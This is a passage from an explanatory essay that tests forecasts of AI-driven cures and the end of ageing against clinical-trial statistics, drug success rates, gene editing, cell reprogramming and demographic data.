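In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, Hassabis says it takes ten years and billions of dollars "to design just one drug", and that AI might reduce this to months or weeks. But trials take up most of those years. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three trial phases and a less than 5% chance of passing all three. Hassabis agrees that trials remain necessary. In a June 2026 interview, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)*, he described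 them as a final check and said that the search "takes all the time".

AI picked the target for rentosertib, a lung drug from the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine, and helped design the molecule. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, discovery took about 18 months instead of the typical four to five years, and the first human trial began in 2021. Phase 3 started in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after that if all goes well. AI therefore saved about three years of discovery, but human testing and review would still take eight or nine years.

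Companies could test a thousand drugs in parallel, so AI might greatly increase the number of new drugs each year even if each trial took as long as it does now. The first of the additional drugs would still not be available until its trials were finished.

### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei knows that trials are slow, and his estimate starts with basic research. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. He concludes that a shortage of talent limits progress, and that with enough artificial talent such discoveries could come at least ten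 times as often. He doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

The CRISPR example is less persuasive than it looks because the delay seems avoidable only in hindsight. A biologist in 1990 had thousands of bacterial oddities to choose from and didn't know which would matter. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* also objects that biology lacks the data and tools that AI would need. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins, learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Nobody has a comparable dataset of diseases and the interventions that cured them.

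Amodei's answer on trials is that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A simple formula supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit at the usual standard of proof, a trial needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, one with twice the effect needs 100, and one with four times the effect needs 25. Amodei points out that regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He argues that about a year per drug would be fast enough for his forecast, provided that a great deal of the work runs in parallel and researchers need only a few successive tries.

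However, trials also have to be large enough to reveal rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a company must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. For example, the Japanese company Takeda developed the psoriasis pill zasocitinib with the help of AI. In its two main trials, 61% and 52% of patients on the drug improved by at least 90% after 16 weeks, against 5% and 4% on placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). Fifteen patients per group would very probably have been enough to show that the drug beats a placebo, but the Phase 3 results Takeda reports cover nearly 3,000 people. People dying of cancer may reasonably accept unknown risks for a drug that clearly works, but people with a skin condition have less reason to.

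Preventive treatments are even harder to test quickly, because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. If 1% of those at risk develop a disease each year, only about ten of every 1,000 untreated volunteers will fall ill annually. Pfizer and BioNTech needed about 44,000 volunteers for their COVID vaccine trial, and got an answer within months only because the virus was spreading so fast. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's, which develops over decades, would take much longer to prove effective unless an early biological sign reliably predicted who would get the disease.

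Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* also objects that raising a drug's chance of success and speeding up its trial are separate problems. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial treats each patient for 52 weeks, yet approval is three to four years away. The other two or three years will be spent recruiting patients, analysing the results and completing the regulatory review. A better molecule does little to shorten these steps, but better-run hospitals and regulators could.

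### Rentosertib's results

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The drug blocks the protein TNIK, which nobody had previously linked to fibrosis.

In the Phase 2a trial, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 11 to 186) and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo (−116 to 76), according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

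This is encouraging, because existing drugs only slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 patients. If the two groups are treated as independent, the difference of 119 millilitres has a confidence interval of roughly −11 to 249, which includes no benefit. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), only 67% of the high-dose group finished the treatment, against 88% on placebo, and seven patients in the trial dropped out because of liver problems. Four of those seven were also taking an approved lung drug.

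The Phase 3 trial should settle whether rentosertib works. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial is meant to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites and will measure how fast their lung capacity declines over a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) calls it the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Whether it is the first depends on the definition, since the American company Generate:Biomedicines had begun a Phase 3 trial of an AI-engineered asthma antibody nine months earlier.

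Zasocitinib is further ahead than either, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide whether to approve it in early 2027. But its target was already well known, and Bristol Myers Squibb sells a pill that acts on the same protein. Reuters' *Le comprimé contre le psoriasis mis au point par Takeda* reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients in a direct comparison, more than 2.5 times the rate for the older pill. AI can evidently help chemists make a much better drug for a target they understand. Rentosertib is the more important test for ending all disease, because many diseases have no good target yet.

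### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

In 2024, researchers at Boston Consulting Group made the best-known count of how AI-discovered molecules fare in clinical trials. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 molecules that had completed Phase 1 succeeded (88%), compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. In Phase 2, about 40% succeeded, close to the historical average.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the contrast to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI can help chemists design for both. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on whether researchers have understood the disease.

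The evidence for both rates is weak. Many AI companies choose well-studied targets and familiar chemistry, so their drugs might have passed Phase 1 without AI. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies also use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supply much of the data themselves. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives a lower industry average of 29% for Phase 2, which would make 40% an improvement, but it reports only ten completed trials. Four successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

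A drug entering trials now has about a 10% chance of approval. If the Phase 1 gain is real and nothing else changes, raising the Phase 1 success rate from around 52% to 88% would lift that chance to 17%. This would be worth billions of dollars to the industry, but five in six drugs would still fail.

*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 conference abstract by Haque and Sai-Palm, counted 117 drugs that companies had developed with some help from AI and tested in people. According to IntuitionLabs, 60 had completed Phase 1 and only eight Phase 2.

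Other projects have failed or fallen behind schedule. The first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, took under a year to design, but its developer dropped it after Phase 1. An eczema cream from BenevolentAI, whose software had proposed the target, proved safe in 91 adults but did not relieve itching or inflammation. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis also runs, had planned to begin human trials by the end of 2025 and later postponed them to the end of 2026. By July it had not announced a drug ready for testing.

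### Simulated cells and simulated patients

A simulated trial would need a model that predicts how a new drug changes cells, how those changes affect organs, and how the patient fares over months or years. If such a model worked, it would remove the slowest part of drug development, so Kurzweil is right about how much it would matter.

The first step, predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, is already difficult. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models. One task was to predict how the activity of thousands of genes in a cell would change when experimenters switched on two genes at once. None of the models did better than the simplest method tested, which added together the changes that each gene caused on its own.

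Larger datasets may change this. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, reported in June 2025 that its State model beat simple baselines after training on more than 100 million cells altered with drugs or genetic changes. Zuckerberg and Chan fund similar work at their Biohub laboratories. However, these models mostly predict gene activity in cells grown in a dish, which is far from predicting whether a patient will breathe more easily a year later.

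Models of whole patients have worked in narrow areas. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of automated insulin pumps. The simulator works because scientists understand how insulin and glucose interact and can measure both every few minutes. European regulators have also accepted a method that uses past patients' records to predict how each trial participant would do on placebo, so trials can reach the same precision with fewer people.

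Predicting who will respond to a drug is much harder. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Adam Chekroud and colleagues trained models on trials of schizophrenia drugs. The models predicted patients' responses well in the trial they were trained on, but did no better than chance on patients from other trials.

Simulations are also least reliable for new kinds of drug, where they would be most useful. A model can learn the effects of existing kinds from data on thousands of patients, but for a target like TNIK, there were no data on blocking it in people with fibrosis until someone ran the trial. Kurzweil's date of 2030 would require models to overcome this problem in about four years, and regulators to trust them. Simulations are more likely to replace some animal tests and shrink some control groups by then.

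### Gene editing as treatment

AI contributed little to some of the most impressive recent cures. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, and technicians edit them so that they make fetal haemoglobin again. Chemotherapy then clears the bone marrow to make room for the edited cells. Of 31 patients researchers had followed long enough, 29 went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

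Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, costs $2.2 million in the United States, and the chemotherapy it requires can leave patients infertile. Developing an approved treatment took 11 years from the first demonstration of CRISPR as an editing tool, even though the disease's genetic cause had been known since the 1950s.

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In about six months, a team designed and tested a base editor for his mutation and packed it into fatty particles that travel to the liver. Unlike a change made in an embryo, the edit should not pass to his children. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. His doctors did not take a liver sample, so they don't know how many cells the treatment corrected. It is too early to call it a cure.

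There are about 7,000 rare diseases, and roughly 95% have no approved treatment. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so even if every one treated a different rare disease, covering them all would take more than 130 years. Reusable gene editing could speed this up because scientists can keep the same delivery particles and editor and change only the short guide molecule that finds the mutation. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed letting success in a few patients treated this way support approval for others. The method suits disorders with a known genetic cause in tissue that doctors can reach, such as blood or liver, but not Alzheimer's or most cancers.

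### Fewer drugs per dollar

The history of drug research suggests that better tools don't automatically produce more cures. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of roughly 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same period, chemists learned to make and screen molecules far faster.

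Scannell and colleagues suggested several causes. New drugs have to be better than effective older ones that are still sold cheaply. Regulators became more cautious after each scandal, and companies with money to spend added staff and projects. Researchers also relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules in laboratory tests that poorly predict effects in patients.

AI could help with the last problem or make it worse. In a 2016 analysis, Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients can be worth more than screening ten times as many molecules. If AI improves the tests, its effect could be very large. If it only supplies more molecules to the same poor tests, companies' drug candidates will fail faster and more cheaply, but nearly as often. Phase 2 results so far have been ordinary, which looks more like the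 second case.

Drug output per dollar stopped falling around 2010. In 2020, Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that it had started to rise, and credited better genetic evidence for targets, more drugs for rare diseases and more flexible regulators. The FDA approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. This improvement began years before any AI-designed drug entered human trials, so AI can't have caused it. Drug development is still expensive. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that it cost the largest companies an average of $2.2 billion per drug in 2024, slightly more than the year before.

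### How health would feed back into research

Healthier scientists would do slightly more research. If illness takes up 5% of the average researcher's working time, curing every disease would give a one-time 5% increase in research effort, or about a fourteenth of a doubling. Ending childhood infections and malnutrition in poor countries would do more, because many more children could grow up to become scientists, but that gain would take a generation.

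Ending disease could speed up research more by freeing money than by adding working time. The United States spends about 18% of its national income on health care and 3.5% on research and development. If ending disease freed a tenth of health spending and all the savings went to research, research spending would rise by about half. This increase would also happen only once, and so far new treatments have usually added to health spending.

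Trial data creates the strongest feedback loop in medicine. Every trial shows how a drug acted in people, and developers can use the results to train models that choose the next drug. Asimov Press argues that AI needs this evidence, especially from small early studies, before it can design better candidates. Each cycle takes as long as a trial, so quick studies in a few dozen volunteers might speed up the loop more than a better model would.

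## Reversing ageing

Curing diseases one at a time would lengthen life less than most people expect, because old people who escape one disease soon get another. Demographers estimated that ending all deaths from cancer would raise American life expectancy by only about three years. Kurzweil, the theorist Aubrey de Grey and several well-funded companies therefore want to treat ageing itself, the gradual damage and loss of function that make most diseases more common in later life. Some treatments have lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%, and the first trial of a therapy meant to make cells younger in the human body began in 2026. Nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in people.

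### What escape velocity would require

Longevity escape velocity is the rate of medical progress at which remaining life expectancy stops falling as a person grows older. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) credits de Grey with coining the phrase in 2004.

Ordinary life tables show how fast that is. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, an American man of 60 could expect another 21.79 years at 2023 death rates, and a man of 61 another 21.04. A year of ageing therefore costs him 0.75 years of remaining life, not a full year, because he has survived a year in which some men of his age died. If medicine added 0.75 years to the expectancy of 61-year-olds during that year, his own would stay level. The gain needed depends on age:

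| Age | Men: years left | Men: gain needed each year | Women: years left | Women: gain needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47.50 | 0.90 | 52.08 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 21.79 | 0.75 | 24.73 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 8.50 | 0.53 | 9.82 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 4.11 | 0.31 | 4.80 | 0.36 |

Kurzweil usually describes the threshold as getting a year back for every year lived. This is stricter than requiring only that remaining life expectancy not fall, because a 60-year-old man who got a full year back would see his rise by 0.25 years. The looser test can mislead at very old ages. A 90-year-old man would pass it with a gain of 0.31 years, but his risk of death would stay high, since one in six men of that age dies within a year.

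De Grey instead defined the threshold by death rates. In *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004), he pointed out that the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age in the range where most people die. If medicine cut the risk at every age by 10% a year, a person would face the same risk next year as this year. Death rates at each age would have to keep halving about every six and a half years.

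Life expectancy has risen much too slowly to offset ageing. According to the Social Security Administration's *Period Life Expectancy* (2023), American men of 65 could expect to live another 11.9 years in 1940 and 18.12 in 2023, an average gain of 27 days a year. The gain would have to be more than nine times as fast to keep a 65-year-old man's remaining life expectancy from falling as he ages.

Kurzweil says that research already gives people back about four months a year, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal. The News International uses a figure of five months in explaining his forecast. Neither figure matches the recorded gains for people aged 65. Both are closer to the twentieth-century gain in life expectancy at birth, which Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* puts at about three years per decade, or 3.6 months a year. Much of that gain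 came from preventing deaths among children and young adults, which raises life expectancy at birth without giving a 65-year-old any extra time.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's forecasts for the end of ageing have changed little. According to an older Scientific American column, he and the physician Terry Grossman expected biotechnology to halt ageing and nanorobots to reverse it by about 2030. He has since given 2029 as the year when people will start to gain a full year of life expectancy for each year they live, and in 2026 he gave 2032.

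He also claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to rejuvenate him to a biological age of 40, according to Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025). He turned 76 in 2024, and no such treatment existed.

Kurzweil's 2032 date depends on the simulated trials he expects by 2030, and ageing would be harder to simulate than most diseases because it affects every organ. Ynetnews notes that he does not promise immortality, since people would still die in accidents, disasters and some infections.

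### De Grey's argument from repair

De Grey thinks of ageing as the build-up of damage that metabolism causes as a side effect, and proposes to repair the damage periodically instead of trying to prevent it. He sorts the damage into seven categories: lost cells, cells that should have died but have not, mutations that lead to cancer, mutations in mitochondria (the structures that supply cells with energy), waste inside cells, waste between cells, and chemical links that stiffen tissue. Doctors would need a treatment for each category, but they would not need to understand everything that causes the damage or use computers to simulate the body.

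The treatments would not have to be perfect either. De Grey calculated that a 30% increase in healthy lifespan would give the first patients about 20 more years. Researchers could use that time to develop better treatments, which would extend the patients' lives again. Each cycle of this feedback loop would take about 20 years. He concluded that if the required fall in death rates continued indefinitely, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

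The argument depends on each round of treatments being about as good as the last. If the first round fully repairs five of the seven kinds of damage, patients will live until the other two kill them, so the second round will have to succeed where the first failed. Later patients will also be older than anyone in history and may develop kinds of damage nobody has seen. De Grey replies that researchers would have 20 years and much better tools. That may be enough, but progress would also have to continue without long interruptions. According to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024), between 2019 and 2021 the COVID-19 pandemic wiped out a decade of gains in global life expectancy.

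De Grey proposed a test in mice that would persuade the public. Researchers would start treating mice two-thirds of the way through a normal life and treble the time they had left, so that mice that usually live three years would live five. In 2004 he thought this very likely within ten years if funding reached perhaps $100 million a year. Nobody managed it by 2014, but his foundation never had nearly that much money, so the missed date is weak evidence against his theory. He wrote that effective treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and could take 100. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036.

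### How partial reprogramming works

Many investors now favour restoring cells' epigenetic marks, a method that de Grey's 2004 list did not include. Nearly every cell in the body has the same DNA, and these chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging help determine which genes are active. The marks change with age. The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, who co-founded the company Life Biosciences, argues that ageing comes largely from the loss of the information they carry, "not irreversible damage" (Life Biosciences, 2026). If he is right, restoring the marks could make an old cell work like a young one.

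In 2006 the Japanese researchers Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can reset a cell almost completely. The genes, *Oct4*, *Sox2*, *Klf4* and *c-Myc*, make proteins that switch many other genes on and off. When the researchers kept all four active in mouse skin cells for a few weeks, some of the cells became stem cells able to turn into almost any type. This removes most of the epigenetic signs of age, but the cell also loses its specialised function, so fully resetting a patient's heart cells would not help the patient.

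Partial reprogramming means switching the reprogramming genes on briefly, then off again before the cell loses its identity as a particular cell type. It relies on some signs of age disappearing first. The right duration probably differs between tissues, and between cells in the same tissue.

Many researchers leave out c-Myc because it drives cells to grow and divide and is overactive in many cancers. In 2007 Yamanaka's team bred mice from reprogrammed cells, and about a fifth of the offspring developed tumours when the added *c-Myc* gene became active again. Leaving it out reduces the danger but does not remove it, because the other three genes can still turn a cell fully into a stem cell, though more slowly. In 2013 Spanish researchers switched on all four genes in living mice and found teratomas, which are tumours containing a mix of different tissues. In 2023 another team found that continuous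 reprogramming could kill mice before any tumour grew, because cells in the liver and intestine stopped performing their normal functions.

These risks grow with the number of cells treated. Suppose one treated cell in a billion turned cancerous. An eye has about a million retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that connect it to the brain, so treating them all would carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of cancer. The body has roughly 3 trillion cells with nuclei, and treating them all would produce about 3,000 cancerous cells. Success in the eye would therefore not show that the method was safe for the whole body. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a cancer biologist, expresses doubt that reprogramming or any other prominent proposal can let people live as long as they like without serious side effects.

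### Reprogrammed mice and monkeys

In 2016 Alejandro Ocampo and colleagues at the Salk Institute switched the four genes on for two days a week in mice with a genetic disorder that makes them age prematurely. The treated mice lived about a third longer than untreated ones. This was the first good sign that brief reprogramming could help a whole animal, but a treatment for such a disorder may not work on normal ageing.

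In 2020 Yuancheng Lu, Sinclair and colleagues used only the genes *Oct4*, *Sox2* and *Klf4* (OSK) in the eyes of mice. The genes helped damaged optic nerves regrow and restored about half the sharpness of vision lost in a model of glaucoma, a disease that destroys retinal ganglion cells. In monkeys whose optic nerves were injured, a version called ER-100 reduced the loss of nerve fibres and of electrical signals from the retina, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Life Biosciences reports advances in nonhuman primate studies*. It helped whether it was given before or after the injury.

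The most relevant experiment for lifespan came from the company Rejuvenate Bio in 2024. Carolina Macip and colleagues gave OSK genes to ordinary mice that were already 124 weeks old. The untreated mice lived a median of 8.9 more weeks and the treated ones 18.5, an increase of 109% in remaining life but only about 7% in lifespan measured from birth.

### Three patients with glaucoma

ER-100 is the first partial-reprogramming therapy tested in people. Doctors inject one eye with a modified virus that carries the three OSK genes into the eye's cells. The genes stay off until the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, and switch off again when the patient stops taking it. This gives the doctors some control if something goes wrong.

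The trial will treat up to 18 people, starting with 12 who have glaucoma (Cassella, 2026, *World First*). The other six will have damage from a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. Doctors will follow them all for up to five years (FindATrial, *ER-100 treatment for open-angle glaucoma and non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*).

Life Biosciences reported results from the first three glaucoma patients in October 2026. The patients took doxycycline for 56 days after the injection and had no serious side effects. The company attributed their milder problems to the procedure, the steroids they took against inflammation, or existing conditions. The trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose for the next patients.

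Two of the three patients also did better on a standard test that measures the faintest light a person can see at many points in the field of vision. In both, at least 28% of the points improved by more than 4 decibels, which means the patient could see light there that was more than 2.5 times dimmer than before.

That is encouraging for patients, because sight lost to glaucoma does not normally return. But the trial has no control group, and people often improve on this test with practice. Scores at damaged points can also vary a lot from day to day. The company did not report how many points got worse, or what happened after the patients stopped the antibiotic. Fifty-six days is too short to rule out cancer.

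Park (2026) reported the results in TIME under the headline *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. The results don't establish that the cells were rejuvenated, because the doctors measured sight and not the age of the cells. Treatments that don't reprogram cells can also improve sight. Another company's glaucoma trial compared PER-001, an implant that releases a drug to improve blood flow in the eye, with a control group. Retinal Physician's *Implant May Modify DR Progression* reports that 37.5% of patients on the high dose gained at least 7 decibels in chosen regions, compared with none of the controls.

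Even if larger trials confirm that ER-100 restores sight, they will not show whether it lengthens life, because retinal ageing causes very few deaths. The benefit also might not last. Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist quoted by Cassella, points out that ER-100 does not lower the eye pressure that often contributes to glaucoma, so the disease could damage the restored cells again.

### Drugs that lengthen the lives of mice

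Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, is the best-tested treatment for ageing in mammals. It blocks a protein that makes cells grow when food is plentiful. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported that it lengthened the lives of ordinary mice in three laboratories, even though treatment began when the mice were 20 months old. In 2025 Lisonia Gkioni and colleagues found that combining rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib lengthened the lives of mice more than either drug did alone.

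Drugs called senolytics kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay alive and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. In 2018 Ming Xu and colleagues gave old mice dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, with quercetin, a plant compound. The table compares the results with those of reprogramming:

| Treatment in mice | Reported effect | Increase measured from birth |
|---|---|---|
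| Rapamycin, from 20 months | the last tenth of the mice survived to greater ages | 9% in males, 14% in females |
| Rapamycin with trametinib | longer median lifespan | about 30% |
| Dasatinib with quercetin, from about 24 months | 36% more remaining life | about 6% |
| OSK genes, from 124 weeks | 109% more remaining life | about 7% |

Treatments that start late have less time to work, so the results in the last two rows are better than they look when compared with the second. They are also more relevant to people who are already old. But none of the four results comes close to meeting de Grey's test, which requires a 67% increase from a treatment begun late in life.

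These gains may not carry over to people. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts, but the proportional effects in mice are usually much smaller. De Grey himself argued that treatments imitating a restricted diet would add about the same number of months in a long-lived species as in a short-lived one, not the same percentage. Rapamycin shares some effects with such a diet. A 30% gain would add 24 years for a person who would otherwise live to 80, but gaining only as many months as a mouse does would add less than one year. Experiments on monkeys have not settled which estimate is closer, because monkeys on a restricted diet lived longer in one long American study but not in another.

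Human trials of these drugs have been disappointing. In 2019 a drug that acts on the same protein as rapamycin failed to prevent respiratory illness in a trial of about 1,000 older people. A year later a senolytic injection did no better than a placebo in a trial of 183 people with knee arthritis. In PEARL, a 48-week trial of weekly rapamycin published in 2025, the drug did not significantly reduce abdominal fat, the main measure, although women on the higher dose gained some muscle. None of these trials was large or long enough to show an effect on lifespan.

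Companies with newer methods have published less. Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of NewLimit, has announced a prototype drug that he says reverses the age of some human cells and restores functions they had when young, according to The News International. It has yet to be shown to work in a person. In 2025 OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences reported that an AI model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins, raising the activity of stem-cell genes more than 50-fold in laboratory tests. AI can evidently make reprogramming more efficient, but partial reprogramming also requires stopping before cells become stem cells, and stronger proteins could make that harder.

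### Ageing clocks

Measuring whether a treatment extends people's lives takes too long for most companies, so many use an ageing clock instead. The best-known clocks measure methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, at hundreds of sites. Software multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results, much as a polygenic score adds up genetic variants. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock used 353 sites and usually estimated a person's age to within about four years.

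An epigenetic clock can predict age accurately without measuring what causes ageing. Grey hair also predicts age, but dyeing it does not extend life. The problem is especially serious for reprogramming, which acts directly on the kind of marks that the clocks measure. A treatment could reset those marks without repairing mutations, clearing waste or softening stiffened tissue.

In 2019 the cryobiologist Greg Fahy reported on a small trial in which nine men took growth hormone and two other drugs for a year. By the end, their ageing clocks read about a year and a half younger than at the start. But mice that make too much growth hormone die early, and mice that cannot respond to it live unusually long. The treatment may have made the men healthier, but the clock results don't show whether they will live longer.

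Clocks also give conflicting results. In a two-year trial in which healthy adults ate about 12% less, one clock showed that ageing had slowed by 2–3%, while two others showed no significant change. Before doctors can use a clock in place of a lifespan study, researchers will have to show, in at least a few trials that count deaths, that treatments which lower its reading also make people live longer.

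### Olshansky's case against radical life extension

S. Jay Olshansky, an emeritus professor of public health at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Popular Mechanics that longevity escape velocity is "voodoo demography", according to a translation by 24 Kanal. In 2024 he and his colleagues published an analysis of death rates in the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with very long-lived populations. In Hong Kong and the eight countries, life expectancy at birth rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, or about 0.22 years per year. The gains mostly slowed over the period. In several countries, including the United States, they fell below 0.2 years per year, according to Healio.

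Olshansky's explanation is that medicine has already prevented most early deaths. Saving a child can add 80 years of life, but curing an 85-year-old of one disease may add only two or three before another kills them. Each further year of life expectancy therefore requires a larger cut in death rates than the last. His team concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 this century unless researchers find a way to slow ageing substantially.

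Nobody has verifiably lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. The biologist William Mair makes a similar point about maximum lifespan in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). Blagosklonny (2021), however, argues in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that treatments for ageing raise maximum lifespan in animals, and that medicine has so far treated people only for individual diseases.

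### Steele's case for optimism

The science writer Andrew Steele argues for optimism in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (Steele, 2026). His title is much bolder than his argument, which is that people need only survive until the next useful treatment. A child born in the 1950s might have escaped polio thanks to a new vaccine, avoided a heart attack in the 2000s with statins, and lived to benefit from a new cancer drug in the 2020s. The average adult in a rich country is about 40 and can expect to live another 40 years, which leaves a lot of time for discoveries.

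Steele also points to results that would have seemed remarkable ten years ago. In one trial, 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin injections after receiving cells grown from stem cells. In another, editing a gene in the liver sharply lowered patients' cholesterol. He thinks AI could speed up such discoveries. In an interview described in Chace's *Andrew Steele*, he estimated that reaching escape velocity might take only $100 billion of research, and argued for making such estimates in money rather than years.

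These impressive treatments are mostly the kind of progress that Olshansky's figures already include. Polio vaccines and statins helped raise life expectancy by a couple of months a year, and Steele accepts that continuing the trend would add only a few years by the time today's 40-year-olds are old. His optimism therefore depends on a new kind of treatment. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that past trends come from a medical industry that treated the diseases of old age, and that companies have only recently begun to treat the causes of ageing.

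Olshansky's forecast makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing, which he considers worth pursuing. His data are strong evidence against Kurzweil's claim that medicine is already a third of the way to longevity escape velocity. They are much weaker evidence about what a successful treatment for ageing would do, because nobody in the data received one.

He also argues that proof would take decades, because a treatment said to add 20 years of life has to be shown to add them. This is only partly right, since a very large effect would be obvious within two years. Suppose a treatment gave 70-year-old men the health of 50-year-olds, and 1,000 men received it while another 1,000 did not. At the death rates in the Social Security table, about 47 of the untreated men would die within two years, but only 11 of the treated ones. A drug that cut death rates by 20%, about the difference that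 two or three years of age make at 70, would need a trial of roughly 6,500 people lasting five years.

It would take decades to find out whether the benefit lasts. Death rates might stay low for five years and then rise quickly as some untreated kind of damage built up. De Grey's loop depends on each treatment working until the next one is ready, so even a spectacular two-year result in 2030 could not show that anyone had reached escape velocity by 2032.
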